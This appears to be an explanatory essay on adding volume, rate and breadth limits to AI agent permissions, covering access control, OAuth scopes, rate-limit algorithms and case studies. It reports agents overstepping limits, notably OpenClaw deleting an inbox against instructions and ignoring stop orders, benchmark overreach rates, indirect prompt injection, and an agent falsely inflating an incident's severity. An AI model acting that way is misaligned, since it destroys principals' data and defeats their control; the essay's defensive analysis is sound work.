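# Limits on the amount, rate and breadth of what AI agents may do

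## What a permission covers and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools on someone's behalf. The permissions people give to agents usually specify which actions an agent may take on which resources, such as reading customer records or sending mail from a company address. They seldom specify how many records it may read, how many messages it may send, or how fast it may do either. People working in database security and network engineering have long asked whether permissions should also limit these quantities, and how to do so, and the use of agents has made the question current again.

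An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A tool call is one request from the agent to an outside program. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to other software. In a sample call from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the request contains a tool name, "get_weather", and one argument, "New York", and the reply gives the temperature in a few lines of text. A call that deletes a file or pays an invoice has the same format. The model chooses its calls as it works, in an order nobody set beforehand. Agents that send email and spend money are now ordinary consumer products. In December 2026, for example, OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

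### How a system decides

Access control is the part of computer security that decides which requests are allowed. At its simplest, it is a function that takes a subject (who is asking), an action and an object (what the action falls on, which many standards call the resource) and returns "allow" or "deny". *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale) sets out a standard way for one program to ask another for such a decision. In one of its examples, the subject is the user alice@example.com, the action is "can_read" and the object is account 123. The caller may add context, such as the time of day, and the answer is true or false.

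For agents, the natural place for the check is between the model and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a product in which a gateway intercepts the agent's calls and checks each one against the customer's policies before letting it reach the tool. Because the policies are outside the agent's code, they still apply when the model has misread its instructions.

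A large company has too many employees and files to write a separate rule for each pair, so administrators write rules for roles ("support staff may read customer records") or for attributes, which are properties of the subject, the object or the circumstances ("only from a company device"). AWS documents a policy language, Cedar, in which one rule can combine roles and attributes.

An agent's permission to use someone's account at another company usually takes the form of an OAuth scope. OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. When the principal approves, the agent's software receives an access token to send with its requests. The token carries scopes, which are labels for kinds of access, such as "files:read". The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a token with every web request to a protected server. If the agent tries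 to write a file with a token that covers only reading, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, which the agent's software can then request.

Roles, attributes and scopes specify more precisely who may do what to which thing, but in their usual form none of them takes earlier actions into account. A check that looks only at the current request is called stateless, and one that also looks at earlier actions is called stateful. Gazitt and colleagues note that many authorization systems are stateless and rely on the caller to supply every relevant fact. In their account, a caller may ask about three documents in a single message, but the three questions remain independent, and the system may answer them one after another or all at once. A user who may read each document would therefore get three approvals for three documents, and three thousand approvals for three thousand documents.

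(A stateless system could still enforce a total if the caller passed the total in. Attributes may be numbers, and nothing stops a caller from attaching "records read today: 412" to a request. But then some other program has to keep that count, keep it correctly, and keep it where the agent can't edit it. The subject attributes that Gazitt and colleagues list as examples are department, group membership, device and network address.)

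In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard for tool calls, dropped sessions, which had tied a series of requests together. Each request is now independent, and any copy of a server can answer it without consulting storage that the copies share. Developers had asked for this change because it makes large services easier to run. But a running total across requests needs a shared record, and sessions were a convenient place to keep one. Servers can still keep a total by other means. The protocol also requires them to limit the rate of tool calls, but leaves the number, the unit and the period to whoever runs the server. A few policy languages can now set limits based on earlier calls, such as one from AWS that can express "at most 5 tool invocations per session".

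### A support agent with modest rights

Suppose a company with 100,000 customers puts an agent on its support desk. The agent may read any customer's record and send mail. For a normal ticket, it needs to read one to three records (the customer's own, perhaps a colleague's on the same account) and send one reply.

Suppose that on some ticket the agent reads all 100,000 records. The cause might be a bug, a confused plan, or an instruction that an attacker hid in the customer's email. The access check runs 100,000 times. Each time, the subject is the support agent, the action is reading and the object is a customer record, so the access control is working correctly when it allows every read under the policy.

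The standard advice for keeping permissions tight is the principle of least privilege, classically stated in 1975, that every program and every user should run with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This is good advice, and it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It reduces the set of rights by removing either a kind of action, such as deleting, or an object, such as the payroll file. The Model Context Protocol's guidance on OAuth scopes applies the same principle, so an agent's software should request only the scopes its intended operations need. At the support desk, the agent would lose the right to delete records and the right to see payroll. It would keep the right to read any customer's record, because the next ticket could come from any customer, so the least privilege for the job still covers the whole database.

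Designers in the 1970s sometimes treated a difference in amount as a difference in kind. In one example from the period, an airline's reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers the clerk can name, but may not print the full list of reservations, which is a separate object with its own permission. This works well only as long as supplying names is slow, because a program that can go through customer numbers from 1 to 100,000 can assemble the list itself.

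A reasonable objection is that narrowing the agent's rights for each ticket would solve the problem. A ticket from customer 4,711 would let the agent read only record 4,711. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, largely takes this approach. It gives each task its own short-lived grant, such as permission to read three named tables for the next ten minutes. Where someone can name the records in advance, a company should use grants like these, because they work better than any numerical limit.

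Often nobody can say in advance which records an agent will need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent's plan is usually incomplete when it receives its authority, and that it may find out which resource it needs only after looking at the first results. The support agent opens one record, sees that a different account paid the invoice, and needs that account's record too. So the grant has to cover records the agent hasn't yet identified, which in practice means access to a whole table rather than a single row. If that grant lasts ten minutes, the agent can read all 100,000 records at about 167 a second, or with a single bulk query if the tool accepts one. A limit on quantity lets the company permit about three records without having to specify them beforehand.

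### Volume, rate and breadth

"How much" covers several quantities, and they come apart quickly in practice.

- Volume is the total quantity of action over a task or a period. One can count it in calls, records, messages or money.
- Rate is volume per unit of time.
- Breadth is the number of different targets touched, such as people, accounts, files or machines.

An agent that sends 500 messages to one customer has a volume of 500 and a breadth of 1. If it instead sends one message to each of 500 customers, the volume is the same but the breadth is 500. The first case angers one customer, and the second may be an unauthorised mailing campaign. Either could take a minute or a year, and this difference in rate affects whether anyone is likely to notice before the agent finishes.

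A numerical limit also needs to specify what it counts. Reading ten thousand records and modifying ten thousand carry very different risks, as Silverlock observes, so a single count of "actions" would hide most of the differences that matter. The support agent needs separate allowances for records and messages.

With those terms the proposal takes one line. Let $r_t$ be the current request and $C$ the ordinary access check. Let $q(r_t)$ be the quantity that this request would add, $Q_{t-1}$ the quantity that earlier allowed requests have already added, and $L$ the limit. Then

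$$\text{allow } r_t \quad\text{if and only if}\quad C(r_t) = \text{allow} \ \text{ and } \ Q_{t-1} + q(r_t) \le L.$$

A cash machine will refuse a withdrawal that would take the day's total over the card's limit, even if the card is genuine and the PIN is right.

Whether the rule controls volume, rate or breadth depends on $q$ and on the window over which $Q$ is totalled. For volume, $q$ is the number of records in the request and the window is the whole task. For rate, the window is a stretch of time, such as the past hour. For breadth over a task, $q$ counts only targets the agent has not touched before, so opening the same record again adds nothing.

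Suppose a breadth limit allows the support agent to read at most five records per ticket. A normal ticket requires one to three, so the limit doesn't affect it. If an attacker controls the agent, the limit blocks the sixth request, which the ordinary check would have allowed. The agent still isn't safe, because it can read five records it shouldn't, but the limit reduces the loss on that ticket from 100,000 records to five.

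The sum has to include the current request. If the rule compared only $Q_{t-1}$ with $L$, an agent that had read nothing so far could read the whole database in one large call. Capping the size of each call, which a stateless check can do, is no substitute for limiting the total, because an agent allowed ten records per call could still read the whole database in 10,000 calls.

More generally, a stateless policy defines which individual requests are acceptable, so it accepts any sequence of those requests, however long. A limit on quantity has to define which sequences are acceptable. In Zhou and Zhang's formal treatment, too, cumulative policies permit or forbid execution histories. $C$ therefore cannot enforce the limit, however carefully it is written, if it evaluates one request at a time without the running total. A rule that tracks the total also needs a value for $L$, which the formula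 does not supply.

### Why people could do without the number

Companies have long relied on plain allow-or-deny permissions despite these gaps. Support-desk employees, for example, have had free access to customer databases for decades. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) argues that access control developed around human users and often gives them privileges broad enough to do serious harm. That was tolerable on three assumptions, all of which agents weaken: most users act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter the rest, and people act at a limited rate, whether rightly or wrongly.

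A support worker who opens a record every 30 seconds and does nothing else for eight hours a day gets through 960 records a day. Opening all 100,000 would take 104 working days, or about five months. An agent making ten calls a second needs under three hours. During the worker's five months, a colleague might wonder what is going on, someone might look at a log, or the worker might reconsider. The permission didn't need to state a rate when only staff used it, because their working speed already limited how many records they could open.

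Security has relied on human slowness before. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities. An intruder typing one every five seconds would need 26 days without sleep to try them all, which could be considered adequate protection. A computer trying a million a second would need about half a second.

Silverlock reaches the same conclusion about corporate networks. Google's BeyondCorp, the design that persuaded many companies to stop trusting requests merely because they came from inside the company network, assumed a person working at a device at human speed. Cloudflare's own controls against data leaks were also first built for people, who leak "at human speed and in human quantities". Cloudflare builds such controls, so its account of what their designers assumed has some value as evidence. But it also sells products in this area, and neither work measures how much protection human pace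 gave.

The assumption of good faith can fail even when the agent isn't malicious and its principal is honest. In an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, a file or an email, and the agent reads them and acts on them. Du and colleagues write that agents "are not themselves deterred by real-world consequences". The company that runs the support agent can still face a lawsuit or a fine, so it has good reason to restrain the agent. But the agent lacks the hesitation of an employee who knows, while opening the four-hundredth record, that somebody may ask about it.

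Ordinary software has always run at machine speed and can't feel shame, but programmers specify what it does. A payroll script reads every employee's record because a programmer wrote a loop that does so, and it will do the same thing next month. Du and colleagues describe earlier software as tightly scoped and largely deterministic, and they add that agents may take actions that the rules permit but that a typical human user would rarely take. Companies could give a script broad rights because they knew what it would do with them, and could give a clerk broad rights because a clerk is slow and has a job to lose. An agent with the same rights works as fast as a script, but nobody has written out its steps in advance.

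## How permitted actions add up to harm

The support agent that reads 100,000 records is hypothetical. In the best-documented real cases, the software also had valid access and did only what the access rules allowed, but something other than the amount went wrong first. A numerical limit usually restricts how much harm follows but doesn't prevent the initial failure.

### An inbox in February 2026

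Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had been using a small test inbox to try out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage its owner's email. It suggested messages to archive or delete, and this worked well for weeks. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she then used it on her whole inbox. Her instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, asked for suggestions and ended "don't action until I tell you to".

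The agent started deleting messages anyway. Yue blames the size of the inbox. A language model can take in only so much text at once, including both the user's instructions and whatever the agent has read. When that space fills up, OpenClaw condenses the older text, a step known as compaction. The test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction, but the real one did, and Yue's instruction to wait was lost. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that a rule in the agent's separate memory file would have survived.

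Yue's screenshot, as Willison describes it, shows that the agent ran a search that returned up to 20 messages, then tried what it labelled a "nuclear option", a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. A later comment in its commands reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete emails, so the number remains uncertain.

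OpenClaw had the technical right to trash any message in the account. Yue had authorised no deletions at all, so the very first one was already wrong, and a mail tool that let the agent read but not delete would have prevented the whole episode. (She presumably wanted the agent to delete the messages she approved, so it would have needed the right at some later point.)

If the mail tool had refused to delete more than 20 messages an hour without a new confirmation from Yue, she would have lost at most 20 messages in the time it took her to reach the computer. The tool would also have kept its count outside the model's text, where compaction couldn't remove it.

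A limit on reading might also have helped. Yue had asked the agent to read mail, but it read so much that it lost its instruction. If it had worked through the inbox in small batches, starting afresh with the full instruction each time, the text might never have grown long enough to need compaction.

### A chatbot's tokens in August 2025

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of its customers had used OAuth tokens to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support requests. In August 2025 an intruder stole those tokens and used them. Google researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025) date the activity from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected.

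The intruder exported large volumes of data and looked for secrets such as the keys to cloud accounts, according to Google's account in SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). This required no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, because the requests carried valid tokens and Salesforce answered them. Google's researchers later found that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, and *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

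The thief got whatever access each company had given its chatbot. No AI agent misbehaved in this case, but someone who takes over an agent by prompt injection could use the agent's access in the same way.

Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, reports that the intruder first logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days, the intruder listed the kinds of data there, counted the accounts, contacts and users, and looked up the limits on Salesforce's API, the interface through which other programs request data. On 16 August, the intruder returned to count the support cases. The next day, a single bulk job copied the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August.

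To stop this, a limit would have had to count records and be set specifically for Drift. Salesforce already had limits, and Cloudflare believes the intruder looked them up to learn what "they needed to respect to avoid detection". Limits on a whole platform have to leave room for its heaviest legitimate users, whereas a website chatbot such as Drift probably needs to read very few old support cases. A limit on the number of calls would not have helped either, because the export was one job.

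If Cloudflare had limited the Drift connection to 500 cases a day, Salesforce would have refused the bulk job. A patient intruder could still have taken 500 cases on each of the nine calendar days from the first login to 20 August, when Salesloft cut the connections, or 4,500 in total. Cloudflare hasn't published how many cases it held. If it held 450,000, the intruder would have taken 1% of them, and about one API token instead of 104 if the tokens were spread evenly. Even one working token can be enough to do serious damage, and the loss would probably have been higher because an intruder with a small allowance would search for the valuable cases first.

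Cloudflare advises giving outside products the least access they need and monitoring for unusually large exports. If Drift only had to open new cases, removing its permission to read old ones would have worked better than any numerical limit. Monitoring alone would have done little to stop the export, since a person alerted when it began would have had 202 seconds to understand the alert and cut the connection.

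### How often agents exceed their authority

Two incidents can't show how common the problem is. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest direct test so far. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its principal had asked for, and expanded them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment, which they call AuthorizationBench. They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

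Each task comes with a written contract in three parts: the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list $\mathcal{O}$ of actions that fall outside the authorisation. The environment leaves those actions technically possible, and it always leaves a way to finish the task without them. After each run, a separate language model reads the full record of what the agent did, along with evidence such as the final contents of its files. Its verdict on a run $T$ amounts to

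$$\text{violation}(T) = 1 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad T \text{ contains at least one action } o \in \mathcal{O}.$$

By this test, agents exceeded their authorisation in 1,315 runs (19.2%). The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best configuration to 26.6% for the worst. A human annotator checked 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts and reached the same verdict on 97. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut (23.5% of runs), than when someone had planted malicious text (17.6%).

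The verdict is yes or no, so an agent that deletes one message against instructions scores the same as an agent that deletes four hundred. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately. Their paper opens with an imagined user, Emily, who asks for suggestions about her inbox and finds that the agent has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotional emails. Emily loses nothing of value, but the agent has overstepped. This seems like the right way to judge whether an agent exceeded its authority, but it means that the 19.2% figure counts a case like Emily's the same as one like Yue's.

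Two of the benchmark's 14 pressures involve quantity. One is an instruction that doesn't make clear how much to do or when to stop. The other is a collection so large that the agent loses track of an early detail that set the boundary, which is more or less what happened to Yue. Zhang and colleagues compare the malicious and ordinary pressures as groups, so their results don't show how much of the overreach came from these two.

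One disagreement between the human annotator and the judging model was also about amount. In that task, a performer asks the AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent. The AI agent must not send the performer's full export, which includes guest lists and venue access codes. It sent the dates plus the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought this went too far, but the model didn't. Both knew exactly what the AI agent had sent, but they disagreed about how much information a request for dates covers.

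Each run of the benchmark stops after about five minutes or 35 turns, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss failures that build up over days or across repeated sessions.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the principal before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask, so the result is uncertain support for limits that make an agent stop and ask. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked nothing until after its first forbidden action.

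### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. It found 4,367 posts that described an agent failing its user in how it carried out a task. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers grouped into 23 categories.

They classed 498 of those failures, or 7.5%, as unsanctioned scope expansion, meaning that the agent took on work outside the task. That figure is a share of reported failures, so it doesn't show how likely an agent is to expand its task. It also doesn't show how much the agents did, because the definition covers changing files or installing things beyond what the user agreed to, and altering one wrong file could be enough.

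Two other categories relate more closely to quantity, and together they make up about a quarter of the failures in the collection. Running on without making progress accounts for 1,017 failures (15.4%), and spending far more time or money than the work needed accounts for 603 (9.1%). One user of the coding tool Cursor described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried 294 times to stop itself. A cap on the number of turns would have ended that loop early, but no rule about which tools the agent may use would have. Judging by their definitions, though, these categories involve losses of time and computing costs, which fall mainly on the agent's own principal. They aren't evidence about mass reading of records or mass mailing.

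Even as a ranking of complaints, the figures may be skewed, because people post about what annoys them and most of the forums are about coding or running models at home. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found essentially no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it ($\rho = 0.03$). Running without progress does seem to be common by either measure, since 11 of the 17 participants who rated it had experienced it. One participant had started setting their own "explicit time and iteration limits", which are the kind of limits on quantity that permissions leave out.

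### Whether the trouble is kind or amount

One objection to this is that overreach concerns what agents do much more than how much they do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) writes that the difficulty for users is "semantic, not numerical". People without a software background have to judge whether a tool will spend money, publish something, delete something or open private data, and they often can't tell from its technical name. Yan's phrase fits the objection, though Yan isn't arguing that amounts are harmless. Yan's experiment, which compared ways of approving an agent's actions, also gives the objection some support.

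The simulated agent in that experiment oversteps seven times in a day. Its oversteps include buying travel insurance for $12, buying an airport lounge pass for $25, permanently deleting an old timesheet and posting publicly that the user is travelling, each in a single act. The user had also asked for a ride to the airport, and a spending limit high enough to pay for the ride might well have covered the insurance too. The size of the payment is therefore little help in catching the insurance purchase, and someone has to notice that nobody asked for it.

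Yue's inbox and the Salesforce theft also support the objection. Yue had forbidden any deletion without her approval, and no company had agreed to let the intruder read anything. The first deletion and the first read were therefore already unauthorized, and a better rule about kinds of action or a better identity check could have prevented all of the loss.

Amounts still matter, because preventive rules sometimes fail, and the amount then largely determines how much harm results. Emily's agent and Yue's agent broke the same sort of instruction, but Emily could check a handful of deleted messages in a minute, while Yue faced a loss in the hundreds. A limit also works without anyone having to recognise the wrong act. The mail tool can stop at 20 deletions whether or not the twenty-first would be a mistake.

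Rules about single actions also miss one kind of harm even when they work perfectly. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, writes $P$ for the set of actions that the platform permits and $D \subseteq P$ for the set that the agent's instructions assign to it. Kanchi studies agents that change something by an action in $P$ but outside $D$, such as cancelling another agent's job. Yue's agent did something similar when it deleted mail without approval. But even when every action lies inside $D$, the total amount can still be wrong, as when the support agent reads all 100,000 records for one ticket.

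Kanchi's experiments show that staying inside $D$ doesn't prevent harm. In one, two agents each handle a security incident and compete for a single slot that both need. Kanchi tested two defences, and both blocked every attempt to tamper with the other agent's incident. Neither caught an agent that overstated the severity of its own incident to take the slot. But this harm again came from the kind of action, a false report, rather than the number of actions. None of the experiments tested whether many honest, properly assigned actions add up to damage, so that part of the reply rests on arithmetic and on hypothetical cases like the support desk.

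### What nobody has counted

In the evidence so far, most recorded overreach starts with an act of the wrong kind, and the amount then determines how bad it gets. That is a reason to treat numerical limits as a second line of defence, behind well-chosen rights. But Zhang and colleagues looked for actions on a list of forbidden ones, and Yan scripted seven single acts. Studies designed like this will find acts of the wrong kind no matter how common excessive amounts are, so the share of overreach that is purely a matter of quantity is unknown and could be small.

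The most useful missing measurement is the ratio of what an agent accesses to what its task needs. If a support ticket requires three records and the agent opens five, the ratio is about 1.7; if it opens 3,000, the ratio is 1,000. With ratios for a few thousand ordinary tasks, a company could see whether large excesses happen without an attacker and how low it could set a limit before it blocked legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues have released their benchmark, so someone could start by counting the records and messages in its runs, although five-minute tasks would provide little evidence about agents that work for days.

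Incident reports would be more useful if they included totals. The number of messages Yue lost and the number of support cases Cloudflare held are not public, so the estimates above of what a limit would have saved depend on invented figures. There is also little research on runaway agents. Mittal and colleagues looked for work on agents that run without making progress and found three papers proposing remedies, none of which dealt with an agent acting for a user. The papers they found on the subject used different names for the problem.

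## Counting actions and limiting their rate

Limiting how much an agent does requires choosing what unit to count, where to count it and over what period. A poor choice of unit can make the limit useless, whatever the other two choices are.

### What to count

Calls are the easiest unit to count because a gateway between an agent and its tools can record every one. The Model Context Protocol also uses this unit when it requires servers to limit the rate of "tool invocations". But one call can do almost any amount of work. One of the protocol's sample tools, list_users, takes no arguments and returns every user. Another, execute_sql, runs whatever database query the agent writes, which might read one row or delete 10,000. At the support desk, a limit of five calls per ticket would not protect the database if the agent had a tool like execute_sql.

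Counting records comes closer to measuring harm. The tool or the database has to do this counting, because the gateway can't see how many rows a query touched. It can count changes in time to prevent damage, because most databases let a program make a deletion provisionally, check how many rows it affected and cancel it if the number is too high. The count is still only a rough guide, because records vary a lot in what they contain. One of the support cases stolen from Cloudflare might hold a billing question and another a working API token. And a query for the average age of 100,000 customers returns a single row, which is one reason privacy researchers try to count information instead.

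A limit on how many people or machines an agent affects would naturally count distinct targets. The counter has to store which targets the agent has already affected, match different names for the same target, and detect when one target represents many. For example, an email to an all-staff address lists one recipient but may reach 5,000 people.

Spending on different kinds of purchases can be added together, so a single limit can cover both flights and office chairs. A spending limit works less well for commitments. A subscription at $12 a month costs $12 today and $144 over a year, and for some trades nobody knows the cost until long after the agent has made them.

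A company can count the bytes leaving its network whichever tool the agent used, but secrets take up few bytes. If the 104 API tokens in Cloudflare's stolen support cases were 40 characters each, they would total about 4 kilobytes, far less than one photograph.

A company can also count only the effects that nobody can undo, such as sent messages, completed payments and permanent deletions. The support agent could then redraft a reply any number of times but send only one or two per ticket. This count reflects the harm well, but someone has to classify every tool, and some effects can be only partly undone. After 10,000 mistaken edits, a company can restore its database from last night's backup, but it loses every change that customers and staff have made since then.

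All these units are hard to apply to shell commands, the lines of text that tell an operating system what to do. Coding agents use these commands constantly, and no checker can work out in general, from the text alone, how much a command will do. The command "rm -r reports" deletes a folder called "reports", which may contain three files or three million. A command can also start a script that loops, or download another program and run it.

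The counting therefore has to happen where the effect happens, in the file system, the database or the network connection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) puts some of its checks there for a similar reason. Its design is for agents that operate Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Kubernetes itself checks the changes an agent requests, so the check still applies if the agent uses a stolen token to bypass the gateway.

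### One action and the total

Sometimes a number in a single action shows that the action is harmful. Kubernetes runs several identical copies of a program, and an agent may need to change how many. Podala Narasimha points out that role-based permissions can allow or forbid all such changes, but can't forbid only a change to zero, which would shut the program down. The remedy is a rule that checks the number in each request and rejects zero.

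That rule is stateless, takes little computation, and catches the worst single request. But it would let an agent cut 100 copies to one, or change the number of copies every ten seconds all night. For runaway loops like the second example, Podala Narasimha recommends rate limits, budgets and circuit breakers (which cut an agent off after repeated trouble), but doesn't measure how well any of them work.

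*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on single orders and on totals in a simulated stock exchange. One check refuses any order more than twice the quantity that other traders are offering at the best prices. It may refuse an order for 60 lots (standard trading units) but accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. A cap on the total prevents an agent from splitting orders to avoid the check, because it adds each new order to the agent's orders already waiting on the same side of the market.

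The limits reduced how much trading the agents completed. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as a market maker, offering both to buy and to sell, the full set of checks reduced its completed two-sided trading by about 15%. The checks refused 89 orders, 63 of them for quoting at too many different prices and only 9 for exceeding the cap on the total, so the other rules probably caused most of the reduction. On a simpler task, buying 40 lots cheaply, the cap reduced the share of the order that Claude Haiku 5.5 completed by 5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.5 to 10. The market was simulated and the cap was fairly generous, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a tight cap would reduce trading.

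If only the total is limited, an agent can use up the whole allowance in a single action. With $1,000 for a task and no limit per purchase, one mistaken purchase can cost $1,000. If each purchase is limited to $100, losing $1,000 takes ten purchases, and someone may notice the mistake after the first.

### Limits for a trading agent

In trading, one limit can catch what another misses. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) considers limits on a trading agent's gross exposure, its loss in a day, the value of one order and the number of orders in a period, among others. Gross exposure is the total value of the agent's positions, counting bets on falling prices as well as on rising ones.

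Suppose an agent manages a $200,000 account and may place orders of up to $10,000 each, the figure in one of Shajari's examples. With no other limit, it could place 20 such orders and invest the whole account in one bad idea. A gross exposure limit of $50,000 would stop it after five orders.

But exposure falls again when the agent sells. Suppose it buys $10,000 of shares, sells them straight away and loses $20 on the difference between the buying and selling prices. If it does this 500 times in a day, it loses $10,000, though its exposure never exceeds $10,000. A limit of 40 orders a day would allow only 20 of these round trips, for a loss of $400.

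A daily loss limit of $1,000 would also stop the churning, after 50 round trips. With this limit, nobody has to foresee how the agent will lose money, but the software can measure a loss only after it has happened. If the agent holds $50,000 of shares overnight and they open 10% lower, it has lost $5,000, and the $1,000 limit can only refuse further orders. The exposure limit keeps that loss from being larger.

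So each number covers a case that the others miss. Shajari's experiments with a simulated broker tested when an agent's authority should shrink or recover as conditions change. They don't show which figures would keep losses acceptable.

Even a limit on order size can fail to limit losses when an agent trades options, which are rights to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives an example in which an agent sells an option that can oblige it to buy 100 shares at $100 each. It also buys an option that lets it sell 100 shares at $95, and it receives $1 a share for the pair. If the shares become worthless, the agent loses $4 a share, or $400. If an attacker persuades the agent to skip the second option as a waste of money, the agent can lose $99 a share, or $9,900. Both versions sell one option contract and bet on the same direction,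 so a limit on the number of contracts treats them alike.

For options trading, a better unit is the maximum loss the whole position allows, calculated before the agent places the order. Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems, 22 of which can place orders. Ten of those 22 enforce some limit outside the model before a trade, and only four enforce a maximum loss. In 13 of the 26, the possible loss has no upper bound. They included every broker's agent interface they found and picked some of the smaller projects for variety, so these proportions don't describe trading agents in general.

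### Slowing contact with new machines

An early attempt to limit breadth came from research on computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol, described a "virus throttle" in the paper *Throttling Viruses*. An infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while an ordinary machine contacts new ones slowly and keeps returning to those it has just used. Williamson proposed slowing down only the contacts with new machines and leaving repeat contacts alone.

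The throttle keeps a list of the five machines contacted most recently. A connection to a machine on the list goes through at once. Any other connection joins a queue, and once a second the throttle releases the connection at the front, adds that machine to the list and removes the one contacted least recently. The throttled machine can therefore exchange any amount of traffic with its usual contacts, but it can reach only one new machine a second.

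Williamson tried the throttle on records of people's web browsing and found that it delayed few requests, and most of those only briefly. Nimda, a worm that spread in 2001, tried several hundred different machines a second, so the throttle would slow it several hundredfold. A long queue is also a sign of a worm. At 400 new connections a second, 100 are waiting after about a quarter of a second, a backlog that ordinary use almost never causes. In 2003, Williamson and a colleague, Jamie Twycross, built a version that blocked further connections when the queue reached 100, and it stopped Nimda in under a second.

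This is an attractive model for agents because the limit is soft, so a false alarm usually delays the user by a few seconds. It also requires only a measurement of how many new machines an ordinary computer contacts, not a description of the worm.

The throttle worked so well because infected machines contacted new addresses hundreds of times faster than healthy ones. The gap is even larger between a support agent that opens three records and one that opens 100,000. But some legitimate tasks look exactly like a worm's activity. An agent that has to ask 5,000 suppliers for a new certificate will contact 5,000 new addresses, and no general numerical limit can distinguish that from an unwanted mass mailing.

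Worms also need to spread quickly, because a slow one gives people time to repair their machines. An attacker copying customer records often doesn't need to hurry. Even one new target a second comes to 86,400 a day, which would cover most of the support desk's database.

### Windows and buckets

A rate limit needs a rule for when old actions stop counting. The simplest is a fixed window, in which the counter returns to zero at set times. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting* contrasts this with a sliding window, which always covers the most recent period, such as the last ten minutes.

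Suppose the limit is 100 actions per ten minutes and the fixed windows start at 9:00, 9:10 and so on. An agent can take 100 actions at 9:09 and another 100 at 9:10, which makes 200 actions in about a minute without exceeding the limit in either window. In general, a fixed window with a limit of $N$ can admit $2N$ actions around a boundary. Guaranteeing at most 100 actions in any ten minutes would require a limit of 50, which would also halve what an honest agent can do in each window.

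A sliding window allows at most $N$ actions in any period of the window's length. Each time the agent tries to act, the limiter counts the actions in the period ending at that moment, so there is no fixed boundary to exploit. This requires storing the time of every recent action. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a program that screens agents' tool calls, includes a sliding-window limiter.

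Large websites often use an approximation that takes less memory. It stores only two numbers, the counts for the current window and the previous one, and assumes that the earlier actions were evenly spread. Suppose the limit is 100 an hour and an agent took 100 actions in the last minute before 10:00. At 10:30 this method counts half of them, 50, as falling within the past hour, so it allows 50 more. If the agent takes them, the true total for the past hour is 150. This error matters little when the purpose is to keep a website running, but there is rarely a reason to accept it for agents, because an exact count takes very little memory. A company that limits an agent to 1,000 records a day has to store at most 1,000 times of day.

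The third common method is the token bucket. (These tokens are just counters, unrelated to the access tokens that OAuth issues.) The bucket holds at most $b$ tokens and gains $r$ new ones per unit of time until it is full. Each action removes a token, and an action that finds the bucket empty has to wait or fail. The number of actions $A(t)$ in any stretch of length $t$ then satisfies

$$A(t) \le b + rt.$$

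The bucket holds at most $b$ tokens when the stretch begins and gains at most $rt$ during it, so the agent can remove at most $b + rt$ tokens.

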